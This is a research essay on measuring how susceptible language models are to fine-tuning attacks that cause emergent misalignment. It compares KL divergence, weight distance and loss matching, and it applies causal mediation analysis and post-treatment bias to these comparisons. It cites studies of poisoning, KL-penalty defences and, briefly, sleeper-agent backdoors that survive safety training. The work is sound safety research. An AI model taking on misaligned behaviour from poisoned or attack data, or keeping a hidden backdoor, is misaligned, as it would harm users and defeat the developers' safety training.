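For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the original model gives the response y, and p(y) the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. The divergence is

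KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible response. A response that fine-tuning has made ten times likelier counts for ln 10, or 2.3 nats, weighted by how often the fine-tuned model gives it. The total is zero if the two models are identical and has no upper limit. The experimenter averages it over a set of prompts.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence by sampling. They sample many responses from the fine-tuned model, calculate each one's log-probability under both models, subtract the original model's value from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative, although the true divergence never is.

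Their alternative uses the same sampled responses but, at each position, replaces the difference for the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. They tried it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, which had diverged from the original model by 6.76 nats per response. With one response for each of 512 prompts, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.16 for the simple method.

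*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes a popular estimator that averages (r − 1) − ln r, where r = q(y)/p(y). This quantity is never negative. In an artificial example with a true divergence of 0.005 nats, it cut the standard deviation from 20 times the true value to 1.4 times. On the film reviews, however, Amini and colleagues got an average of 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few sampled responses were much more likely under the original model, which made r enormous. An attack that changes a model a lot could cause the same problem.

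The responses have to come from the fine-tuned model. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page of software documentation, warns that Schulman's formula no longer estimates KL in either direction when the text comes from another source. The simple method has a similar problem when applied to the answers in the attack data. The average of ln p − ln q over those answers is the loss before the attack minus the loss after it, summed over each answer, so the experimenter would unknowingly match the absolute reduction in loss instead of divergence.

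### Choices that change the value

KL is not symmetric, which is one reason RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* cautions that it is not a true distance. KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) gives most weight to what the fine-tuned model does now, so a new behaviour that the original almost never showed adds a lot. KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) gives most weight to what the original did, so it mainly reflects the loss of old behaviour. Researchers use both. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, puts the original first to measure the effect of fine-tuning. Schulman notes that divergences of this kind all reduce to the same quadratic function when the change is small, but after a successful attack the two directions can differ several-fold.

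Response length matters because the divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 1 nat and a 400-token response has a divergence of 4 nats. If an attack teaches one model to write longer answers than the other, its divergence per response will be higher even if both models have the same divergence per token.

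Dividing by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem. A few tokens near the beginning may determine whether an answer is harmful, after which both models would continue in much the same way. If those tokens add 0.9 nats, the average is 0.015 nats per token in a 60-token answer and 0.003 in a 300-token one. Per-token averages also depend on the tokeniser. Reporting both the total and the per-token average, with the same cap on response length for every model, would at least show whether length affects the comparison.

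Sampling temperature also changes the divergence. Below a temperature of 1, a model picks its likeliest tokens even more often. Suppose one token decides whether an answer is harmful, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful option from 1% to 20%, which gives a divergence of 0.43 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the two probabilities become 0.01% and 5.9%, and the divergence falls to 0.32 nats. At zero, each model always gives its top answer, so the divergence is zero if the two answers agree and infinite if they don't. The experimenter should therefore sample responses and calculate their probabilities at the temperature used in the misalignment test.

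The choice of prompts probably matters most. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may answer medical questions very differently from the original model but respond to recipe requests almost identically. A figure such as "2 nats from the original" therefore means little unless readers know which prompts it was measured on.

### Distance in weights

Measuring how far the weights have moved requires no prompts or sampling. The usual measure is the norm of the change, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all the weights. This can be informative within a single model, and Soligo, Turner and colleagues used it to compare narrow and general solutions to the same attack.

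Raw norms aren't comparable across model sizes, because larger models have more weights to add up. If every weight moves by 0.0001, the norm of the change is 8.9 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 26.5 for one with 70 billion. Matching the norms would require moving each weight in the larger model only about a third as far, which might not have the same effect on its outputs.

An update's effect also depends on the pattern of its changes. Changes that all push a layer's output the same way, as in a step with Adam, add up in proportion to the layer's width n. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √n. At a width of 4,096, two updates with the same norm can therefore differ 64-fold in their effect on an output.

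Dividing the change in weights by the norm of the original weights doesn't make it comparable between models. Attention layers contain pairs of matrices that the model applies one after the other. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged, but the same change in behaviour then corresponds to a different change in the weights. Two models could differ in this way because their developers trained them differently. KL divergence depends only on the outputs, so this rescaling doesn't affect it.

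### Reward models and KL as a horizontal axis

Researchers were plotting results against KL before anyone had described emergent misalignment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is trained too hard to score well with a reward model. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so past some point further training raises the responses' scores but lowers their real quality.

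Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy by one of two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The quality scores from the large reward model fitted two simple curves in d, the square root of KL(optimised ‖ original):

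best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it can be calculated without sampling. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it still held at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

KL worked well for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the responses, and also to make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. A change unrelated to the reward can raise KL without changing the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely raising KL. The same objection would apply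 to comparing a supervised attack on one model with a reinforcement-learning attack on another.

The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted real quality against the proxy's score, which training pushes up. In a fine-tuning attack, training acts directly on the attack loss, so this result is a modest argument for matching on loss when the training methods differ.

Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, under the same method. Real quality peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger model had moved less in KL after the same number of steps, so a comparison at equal steps would have measured the two at different stages. This is encouraging for using KL to match models of different sizes, but the comparison covered only two sizes and measured response quality, which is quite different from misalignment.

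Later work extended the approach and added a complication. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grew roughly with

√( min( ln M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds ln M, further divergence brings almost no gain. If attacks follow a similar law, two runs at equal KL could still differ in strength because one had more varied data.

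### KL and forgetting

Broad misalignment may partly be a kind of forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned in alignment training, so it is useful to know what predicts forgetting in general. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

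To find out why, they used a network small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained, using a quadratic fit.

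| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

KL divergence in either direction predicted forgetting far better than any distance in weights, even though every run used the same small network, so differences in size played no part. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to the original in KL, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team deliberately changed the divergence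 and forgetting changed with it.

The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the team attributes to noise in the estimates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the claim in its own experiments and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets, equivalent to an R² of about 0.27. Each KL estimate came from only 100 examples, so noise may again partly explain the weaker relationship, but a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting.

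Shenfeld and colleagues also repeated the supervised runs on science questions with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At all three sizes, reaching high accuracy on the new task meant losing substantial performance on old ones. But the comparison plots accuracy on old tasks against accuracy on new ones, so it doesn't test whether equal KL means equal forgetting at different sizes, which an experimenter who matches models on KL has to assume.

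### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

A more direct test is to hold divergence down during an attack and see what happens to misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a penalty to the training objective:

L = attack loss + λ × KL.

They computed the KL term on the attack data by comparing the next-token distributions of the fine-tuned and original models. A larger λ penalizes divergence from the original more heavily. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. A judge then scored answers to general questions and to held-out questions on the attack's subject. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers without the penalty and with λ = 0.1.

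| Model and attack data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Attack subject, no penalty | Attack subject, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| 7B, legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| 7B, medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| 32B, code | 4.2 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 23.2 |
| 32B, legal | 40.8 | 5.8 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
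| 32B, medical | 35.4 | 2.5 | 64.3 | 37.7 |
| 32B, security | 40.8 | 2.9 | 25.3 | 6.3 |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 85% in every case. Each figure comes from a single run, but an effect this large and consistent is unlikely to be noise. Misaligned answers within the attack's subject also fell, but by a smaller proportion.

Weaker penalties separated the two effects more clearly. With λ = 0.3, the 7-billion-parameter model showed no general misalignment and gave bad medical advice 6.6% of the time. With λ = 0.03, it gave bad medical advice as often as without any penalty (about 52% of the time), but its misalignment on general questions fell from 19.8% to 10.3%. Two runs can therefore give bad answers equally often on the attack's own subject while one is about twice as misaligned on general questions.

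The penalty also blocked harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic tasks that changed the meanings of the operators, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three versions with changed meanings to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. The same amount of divergence can therefore come from learning harmful advice or from learning unfamiliar arithmetic, and matching on total divergence doesn't distinguish between them.

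Giving every model the same λ doesn't match their divergence, either. λ sets how much the attack loss must fall for each additional nat of KL, and models whose loss falls by different amounts will end up at different distances from their originals. To match on KL, the experimenter has to measure it at successive checkpoints and choose checkpoints where it is equal across models.

### Why KL on the test prompts is circular

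Measuring KL on the questions used to test for misalignment mixes the outcome into the measure of attack strength, because the fine-tuned model's responses to those questions include the misaligned answers.

We can work out how much of it the outcome accounts for. Let a be the share of misaligned answers before the attack and b the share after it. Every response is either misaligned or not, and the sum that defines KL splits accordingly:

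KL = b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) + b × KL₁ + (1 − b) × KL₂.

KL₁ is the divergence between the two models' misaligned answers considered on their own, and KL₂ is the same for the other answers. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms set a minimum:

KL ≥ b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

The minimum also holds for rates averaged over many prompts, because averaging the rates first can only lower the right-hand side.

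Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's rate of misaligned answers from 0.1% to 20%. The first term is 0.2 × ln 200 = 1.06 and the second is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.999) = −0.18, so the divergence is at least 0.88 nats. For a model that starts at 1%, the terms are 0.2 × ln 20 = 0.60 and 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) = −0.17, so the divergence is at least 0.43 nats. The minimum divergence needed to reach 20% is therefore about twice as large for the model that started out better aligned.

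Suppose a team compares the two models at 0.5 nats. By the same formula, the model that started at 1% can have a misalignment rate of up to 22%, while the one that started at 0.1% cannot exceed 13%. The better-aligned model may therefore look more resistant only because the team matched the models on divergence. If the same attack takes both models to 20% in the same number of steps, the better-aligned model has diverged further from its original, but this has not protected it any better against the attack.

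This matters less if fine-tuning has also changed the length and tone of the answers. The total divergence may then be several nats, like the 6.76 in the film-review experiment, so a difference of 0.45 between the two minimums has little influence. But the experimenter is then mostly matching models on style.

Reversing the direction of KL makes the starting point matter less:

| Misaligned answers, before and after | Minimum KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) | Minimum KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) |
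|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 20% | 0.88 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 1% to 20% | 0.43 nats | 0.18 nats |

With the original model as the first argument, the minimum divergence approaches −ln(1 − b) as the starting misalignment rate goes to zero, which is 0.22 nats for b = 20%. It then depends on the final misalignment rate and hardly at all on the starting one. If little else changed in the responses, matching on this divergence would amount to matching on the final misalignment rate, and all models would look about equally susceptible.

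The divergence is also harder to estimate for the better-aligned model. Even if nothing else about its responses changed, an estimate from 100 sampled responses would have a standard error of 0.22 nats in the first example and 0.13 in the second. The starting rate is uncertain too, since 0.1% is one answer in a thousand. If the true rate were half that, the minimum divergence would rise by 0.14 nats.

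*DataShield* (2026) shows how easily the overlap arises. It fine-tuned models on harmless-looking examples that it had ranked by their risk of weakening safety, then measured KL divergence from the original model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that was also one of its safety benchmarks. Models trained on the low-risk examples diverged very little. This is a reasonable way to see where outputs have changed, but it is not independent evidence of safety, because a model that still refuses harmful requests much as before will almost automatically have low divergence on them.

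### Attack prompts and neutral prompts

An obvious remedy is to measure KL on held-out prompts from the attack data, such as new medical questions after training on bad medical advice. This measure shows how much the model's behaviour has changed on the task it was trained on, and it no longer depends on the answers to the test questions. Comparing models at equal KL then shows how far a given change on the task spreads to other subjects.

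The results from Kaczér and colleagues show that the two can come apart. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 0.23% of medical questions and 0.08% of general questions before the attack. With the rates after the attack, the formula gives these minimum divergences:

| Medical attack on the 7B model | Minimum KL on medical questions | Minimum KL on general questions |
|---|---|---|
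| No penalty | 2.45 nats | 0.91 nats |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.52 nats | 0.03 nats |

The penalty lowered the first minimum by about two fifths and the second by a factor of nearly 30. The true divergences may be much larger than these minimums, but the table does show that a model can change substantially on the attack's own subject while hardly any change is needed to account for its misalignment elsewhere.

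The starting point still matters on attack prompts. If a model's answers came to follow exactly the same distribution as the attack answers, its KL per response would equal the whole fall in loss per response. Suppose two models start with losses of 1.2 and 0.9 nats per token, both can reach 0.6, and answers are 300 tokens long. The first would end 180 nats from its original and the second 90. If an experimenter stopped both at 90 nats, only the second would have learned the data completely. Like the first model, an aligned checkpoint that initially gives harmful answers a very low probability can again look resistant because it must diverge more to learn the same data.

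Divergence on neutral prompts, such as requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, measures how far fine-tuning has changed the model on subjects that neither the attack nor the test targets. Harmful answers should be rare there, which removes most of the circularity. But emergent misalignment can appear on unrelated subjects, so the experimenter should have the judge score these answers too. If 2% of them are misaligned, up from 0.1% in the original model, the misaligned answers account for at least 0.04 nats of the divergence.

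A strong attack can produce low divergence on neutral prompts. A model could give dangerous answers to every question about power or money and still write the same recipes as before. Conversely, a model that picks up the short, blunt style of the attack data will diverge on every prompt, and matching would stop its training before it had learned much of the harmful content. The choice of prompts is also somewhat arbitrary. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task partly because a language model's existing abilities are too broad to sample properly.

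Training a control copy of the model on good answers to the attack prompts helps to interpret the divergence. If the control diverges from the original on neutral prompts as much as the attacked copy does, most of the divergence probably comes from length, tone and format, so matching divergence across models will do little to equalise how much harmful content they have learned.

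## Which causal question each match answers

Two models can look equally susceptible when compared at the same loss but very different when compared after the same number of steps or at the same KL. These results need not conflict, because each comparison holds something different constant, so it measures a different effect of capability on misalignment.

Capability means how well a model performs in general, and most studies use parameter count as a stand-in for it. Capability can affect misalignment indirectly, by making a model learn the attack data faster, or directly, by changing how misaligned the model is at a given level of fit to that data.

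### Total and direct effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference it makes when patients take as much aspirin as they like. Its controlled direct effect is the difference it makes when everyone takes the same fixed dose.

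In a fine-tuning attack, capability corresponds to the drug and fit to the aspirin. As before, F is a model's fitted fraction after t steps and h is the curve that turns it into misalignment, here with L for a large model and S for a small one. Then

total effect after t steps = h_L(F_L(t)) − h_S(F_S(t))

controlled direct effect at fit f = h_L(f) − h_S(f)

Comparing models at equal steps, examples or compute estimates a total effect, because each model's fit depends on its learning speed. Comparing them at equal fitted fraction is meant to estimate the controlled direct effect.

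The size of the direct effect can depend on the fit at which the experimenter compares the models. Pearl notes that the direct effect is the same at every level of the intermediate variable in linear systems but generally varies in nonlinear ones. Attacks look strongly nonlinear, and the shape differs between datasets. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment from insecure code appeared after models had learned 93% of the task on average, whereas misalignment from reckless medical advice appeared at about 39%. They measured progress differently from the fitted fraction, but the same problem would arise with either measure. A comparison halfway through the insecure-code attack might find no misalignment in any model, and so no direct effect, even if the models differed widely near the end.

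Another way to fix the aspirin dose is to give each patient whatever they would have taken without the drug. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the drug's effect under this rule as the pure direct effect, and Pearl renamed it the natural direct effect. In linear models it equals the controlled effect, so earlier work on those models had no need to separate the two (*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, 2015). In an attack, the experimenter would train the small model for 50 steps, record its fitted fraction, and stop the large model at that fraction.

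In medicine this effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug. It is easier to estimate in fine-tuning because researchers can restart a model from the same checkpoint as often as they like. They still can't observe the same model at two sizes, so they have to assume the small model is a fair stand-in for a less capable version of the large one.

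### An invented pair of models

The following numbers are invented, but they show how much the matching rule can matter. Suppose the fitted fraction after t steps is

f = 1 − exp(−kt),

with k = 0.01 for the small model and 0.03 for the large one. The large model therefore learns three times as fast. Both models give misaligned answers at a rate of 40% × f², so capability has no direct effect. KL divergence from the original model is 2f nats for the small model and 1f for the large one, perhaps because the small model has to change its style more to imitate the attack data.

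A second version of the example is the same except that the large model's alignment is more robust, and its misalignment rate is only 30% × f².

| Where the experimenter compares them | Small model | Large model, first version | Large model, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 6.2% | 24.1% | 18.1% |
| 400 steps | 38.5% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Fitted fraction of 0.5 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
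| KL of 0.5 nats | 2.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% |

In the first version, the large model looks almost four times as susceptible as the small one at 50 steps. The gap grows to about 21 percentage points around step 80, then shrinks to 1.5 points by step 400 as the small model catches up. The whole gap comes from learning speed, so comparing the models at a fitted fraction of 0.5, which the small model reaches after 69 steps and the large one after 23, correctly shows no direct effect.

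Matching on KL makes the large model look four times as susceptible as the small one, although misalignment depends on fit in the same way in both. At a KL of 0.5 nats, the small model's fitted fraction is 0.25 and the large model's is 0.5. Matching on KL therefore replaces a difference in learning speed with a difference in how far each model moves as it learns.

The second version is more troubling because the ranking reverses. The large model is worse at 50 steps and better at equal fit, and both findings are true. Its faster learning outweighs its more robust alignment early in training, but not later. The two models' misalignment rates are equal at about 199 steps, so teams that trained for 100 and 400 steps would both correctly report opposite effects of model size.

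The natural direct effect helps to separate the effect of faster learning from that of the large model's other differences. After 50 steps, the small model has a fitted fraction of 0.39 and a misalignment rate of 6.2%. The large model has a rate of 4.6% when stopped at the same fraction and 18.1% after the full 50 steps, so its faster learning adds 13.5 points. The controlled direct effect depends on the fitted fraction at which the team stops training. The large model's misalignment rate is 2.5 points lower than the small model's at a fraction of 0.5 and 8.1 points lower at 0.9.

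### Bias from matching on a result of the treatment

In the invented pair, the experimenter stops each run at the chosen fit. A team that has already finished its runs may find it easier to pick out models that happened to end at similar losses, or to add the final loss to a regression of misalignment on size. Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for an intermediate variable in this way can give a biased estimate of the direct effect. Randomising the treatment doesn't solve this, because the intermediate variable still depends on chance and on the subjects' own characteristics.

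*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) gives a hypothetical example that shows why this happens. A school randomly assigns some students to a civics class, and researchers later compare how many students vote. They also measure interest in politics after the class, and compare only students with low interest. If the class raised interest, the students who took it and still have low interest are an unusual group, probably from poorer families and unlikely to vote anyway. The low-interest students who never took the class include many whose interest it would have raised. The class can then appear to reduce voting even if it has no effect on voting.

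This is post-treatment bias, which comes from selecting or adjusting on something that the treatment may have changed. In the simplest case, where neither the treatment nor the intermediate variable affects the outcome, the apparent effect is

bias = γ × (average u among the treated − average u among the untreated),

with both averages taken among subjects at the same level of the intermediate variable. Here u is a trait that nobody measured, such as family income, and γ is its effect on the outcome. Randomisation makes the two averages equal across all subjects, but not within a group selected after the treatment. The bias can have either sign and any size, and a larger sample won't remove it.

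Montgomery and colleagues also produced the bias in a real experiment. They showed people a short biography of a state supreme court judge, and told a random group that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Among 1,182 respondents, this endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. The researchers then looked only at respondents who, after reading the biography, rated the judge as politically close to themselves. Among these respondents, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26. It had made the judge seem more conservative, so the respondents who felt close to her were more conservative in the endorsement group than in the control group.

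Even trained experimenters often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had selected on or adjusted for a variable measured after the treatment.

The same thing can happen with attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability and fit have no effect on misalignment, and that what matters is how much harmful text a model saw in pre-training. Such text also helps a model learn the attack data:

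| Model | Harmful text in pre-training | Fitted fraction after 50 steps | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | little | 0.3 | 10% |
| Small B | much | 0.6 | 20% |
| Large A | little | 0.6 | 10% |
| Large B | much | 0.9 | 20% |

The average misalignment rate is 15% at both sizes, so size has no effect on it. But a team that compares only the models with a fitted fraction of 0.6 will compare Small B with Large A and wrongly conclude that being large halves misalignment. Small B reached the same fitted fraction as Large A only because it had seen more harmful text. A regression on size and fitted fraction fits all four models perfectly but gives the same wrong answer, that being large lowers the rate by 10 points.

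Stopping every run at the same loss avoids this bias. If the team trains all four models until each reaches 0.6, no model drops out, the average is still 15% for each size, and the apparent effect of size disappears. So a team that wants to match on loss should set the target in advance and save enough checkpoints to stop each run there, which is much less risky than sorting finished runs by their final loss.

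### Missing models and discarded answers

Selection can return if some models never reach the target. A small model that levels off early drops out of the comparison, and the small models that remain may be unusually good at learning harmful data. Bowen and colleagues lost models for a different reason. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's models on data that included harmful questions and answers, OpenAI's moderation system detected harmful behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled both. Their results for that dataset therefore leave out two models because the attack had worked on them.

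Discarding incoherent answers before calculating a misalignment rate also selects on an effect of the treatment, because fine-tuning affects coherence. The incoherent answers might come mostly from the questions that draw out misalignment, and this might happen more with small models than with large ones.

Montgomery and colleagues describe a remedy for missing outcomes, which is to calculate the result at both extremes. Suppose that 70% of a small model's answers and 90% of a large model's are coherent, and that a fifth of the coherent answers are misaligned in both. If all the discarded incoherent answers were aligned, the misalignment rates would be 14% for the small model and 18% for the large one. If they were all misaligned, the rates would be 44% and 28%. Either model could therefore be worse, even though they appear tied. Reporting misaligned answers as a share of all answers, alongside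 the share that is incoherent, would avoid selecting on coherence without assuming what the incoherent answers would have been.

### Assumptions behind a match on fit

Even a carefully stopped run estimates the direct effect only under certain assumptions. According to *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, researchers estimating the controlled direct effect must adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, or both the intermediate variable and the outcome. For natural effects, *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, adds that nothing may confound the treatment and the intermediate variable, and that the treatment must not affect any confounder of the intermediate variable and the outcome. Montgomery and colleagues describe sequential ignorability, the usual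 form of these conditions, as essentially assuming no unmeasured confounders.

For attacks, the condition on treatment and outcome requires capability to be the only relevant difference between the models. Nobody assigns capability at random, and differences in pre-training data or alignment training can bias a comparison at equal steps just as much as one at equal fit. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their correlation between size and misalignment may partly reflect differences between model families. Comparing sizes within one family reduces this problem. Comparing an aligned checkpoint with its own base model reduces it further, because the developer applied the alignment training to that base model.

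The condition on fit and misalignment is easier to satisfy, because the experimenter chooses when to stop fine-tuning. Pearl notes that an experiment can estimate controlled direct effects if it randomises both the treatment and the intermediate variable. Experimenters can't randomise capability, but they can assign any target fit to any model.

However, they set the fit by changing the number of steps, and extra steps may also affect misalignment in ways that the chosen measure of fit misses. In the second of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had fully learned the insecure-code skill by step 8 but became misaligned only later, so the same level of skill went with very different levels of misalignment. This may be partly because the skill score had reached its maximum while the loss was still falling, which is a reason to prefer loss as the measure of fit.

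How a model reaches a given fit can also affect its misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at a much lower learning rate than usual. The model kept 97.7% of its coding-task performance, but the alignment gap between the secure-code and insecure-code copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. Using different learning rates to bring two models to the same skill may therefore create a difference in misalignment unrelated to capability.

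Whether fit is the right intermediate variable also depends on the kind of misalignment. In the insecure-code runs, scores on the alignment benchmark had an average correlation of only 0.07 with progress on the task. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average correlation was 0.62, and it reached 0.89 in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Matching on task progress would therefore remove more of the effect of learning speed from a comparison of untruthfulness than from one of general misalignment.

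### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The total effect is the right quantity for an attacker with a fixed budget. The experimenter should hold equal whichever resource limits the attacker, such as examples, steps or compute. If the budget is 50 steps, the large model is more dangerous in both versions of the invented example.

If the attacker controls the training, the relevant comparison is between the highest misalignment rates that an equally thorough search finds for each model. This is still a total effect, but it is the effect of a search policy instead of a fixed script. In the second version of the example, the large model can't exceed 30% while the small one approaches 40%, so the large model is safer against a patient attacker even though it was more dangerous with a 50-step budget.

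A scientist who asks whether capability itself weakens alignment needs to estimate the direct effect by comparing models at equal fit. The comparison needs more than one target fitted fraction, because the effect may be absent at 0.5 and large at 0.9. Reporting the total effect from the same runs would also help readers see how much of the difference comes from learning speed.

Equal fit is also useful in practice, because companies that fine-tune for a legitimate purpose often train until the model has learned the task, however many steps that takes. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that produces realistic but incorrect medical advice to test medical students. Its developer wants to know how misaligned each candidate model will be once its bad advice is convincing enough, and a comparison at equal steps would not show this.

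Matching on KL answers a narrower question, which is how much misalignment each model can acquire within a fixed limit on how far it moves from its original behaviour. A company that offers fine-tuning might set such a limit for its customers, and would then want to know the answer. Matching on KL is a poor choice for the scientist's question because the KL can include some of the misalignment being measured.

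### Whether learning speed belongs to susceptibility

Some researchers would reject removing learning speed from the comparison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* counts the faster learning of larger models as evidence that they are more susceptible, and Bowen and colleagues' central hypothesis is that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

There is a good argument for this view. A wooden door that burns through in five minutes is a worse fire door than one that lasts an hour, even if both end up as ash. Fast learning is also a large part of what makes models capable. No large model learns as slowly as a small one, so an effect estimated with learning speed removed doesn't describe any model that anyone will release. On this view, matching on fit removes the danger that researchers set out to measure.

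However, a total effect holds only for the budget at which it was measured. Pearl makes a similar point with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill's total effect depends on how likely the women who take it are to become pregnant. Its direct effect is a more stable biological fact that carries over from one population to another. In the first invented example, the direct effect is zero throughout, but the total effect is 18 points at 50 steps and 1.5 at 400, so knowing only the total effect at 50 steps isn't enough to predict it at 400.

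The two explanations also call for different responses. If large models are worse only because they learn faster, a developer could offset this with fewer steps or a lower learning rate. If their alignment is weaker at any given level of fit, the developer has to change the alignment training.

A model that learns harmful data quickly should also learn from harmless data and safety training quickly, so if speed explained everything, large models ought to be easier to repair. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work on sleeper agents (models with a backdoor) in which safety training removed the backdoor less effectively from larger models. This is some evidence against speed as the full explanation, but a behaviour that appears only after a trigger can survive training that never includes the trigger, however quickly the model learns.

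Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers state how they measure attack strength. Susceptibility at 50 steps includes the effect of learning speed, while susceptibility at a fitted fraction of 0.5 mostly excludes it. A claim that large models are "more susceptible" could refer to either measure if it doesn't specify one.

### An older dispute about forgetting

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Fast learners know more than slow learners at the end of a study session, so if they also remember more a week later, they may have forgotten more slowly or just started from a higher level. By the 1950s, critics were objecting that studies compared retention without first bringing both groups to the same degree of learning. In 1964 Benton Underwood examined how the degree of learning affects the measurement of forgetting.

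In 1983 Slamecka and McElree reported three experiments in which people learned verbal material to one of two levels and took memory tests up to five days later. The gap between the two levels stayed about the same over time, so they concluded that forgetting does not depend on how well people learned the material. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data.

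Loftus compared forgetting to radioactive decay. Two lumps of the same material, weighing 10 and 20 units, decay by the same law, even though the larger one loses more weight per day. Once the larger lump has shrunk to 10 units, it decays exactly as the smaller one did from the start. Loftus therefore proposed comparing how long performance takes to fall from one given level to another, rather than how much is lost per day. In a 1929 study, recall took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 items to 2.05 after moderate overlearning and 4.1 days after heavier overlearning, so people forgot more slowly when they had learned the material better.

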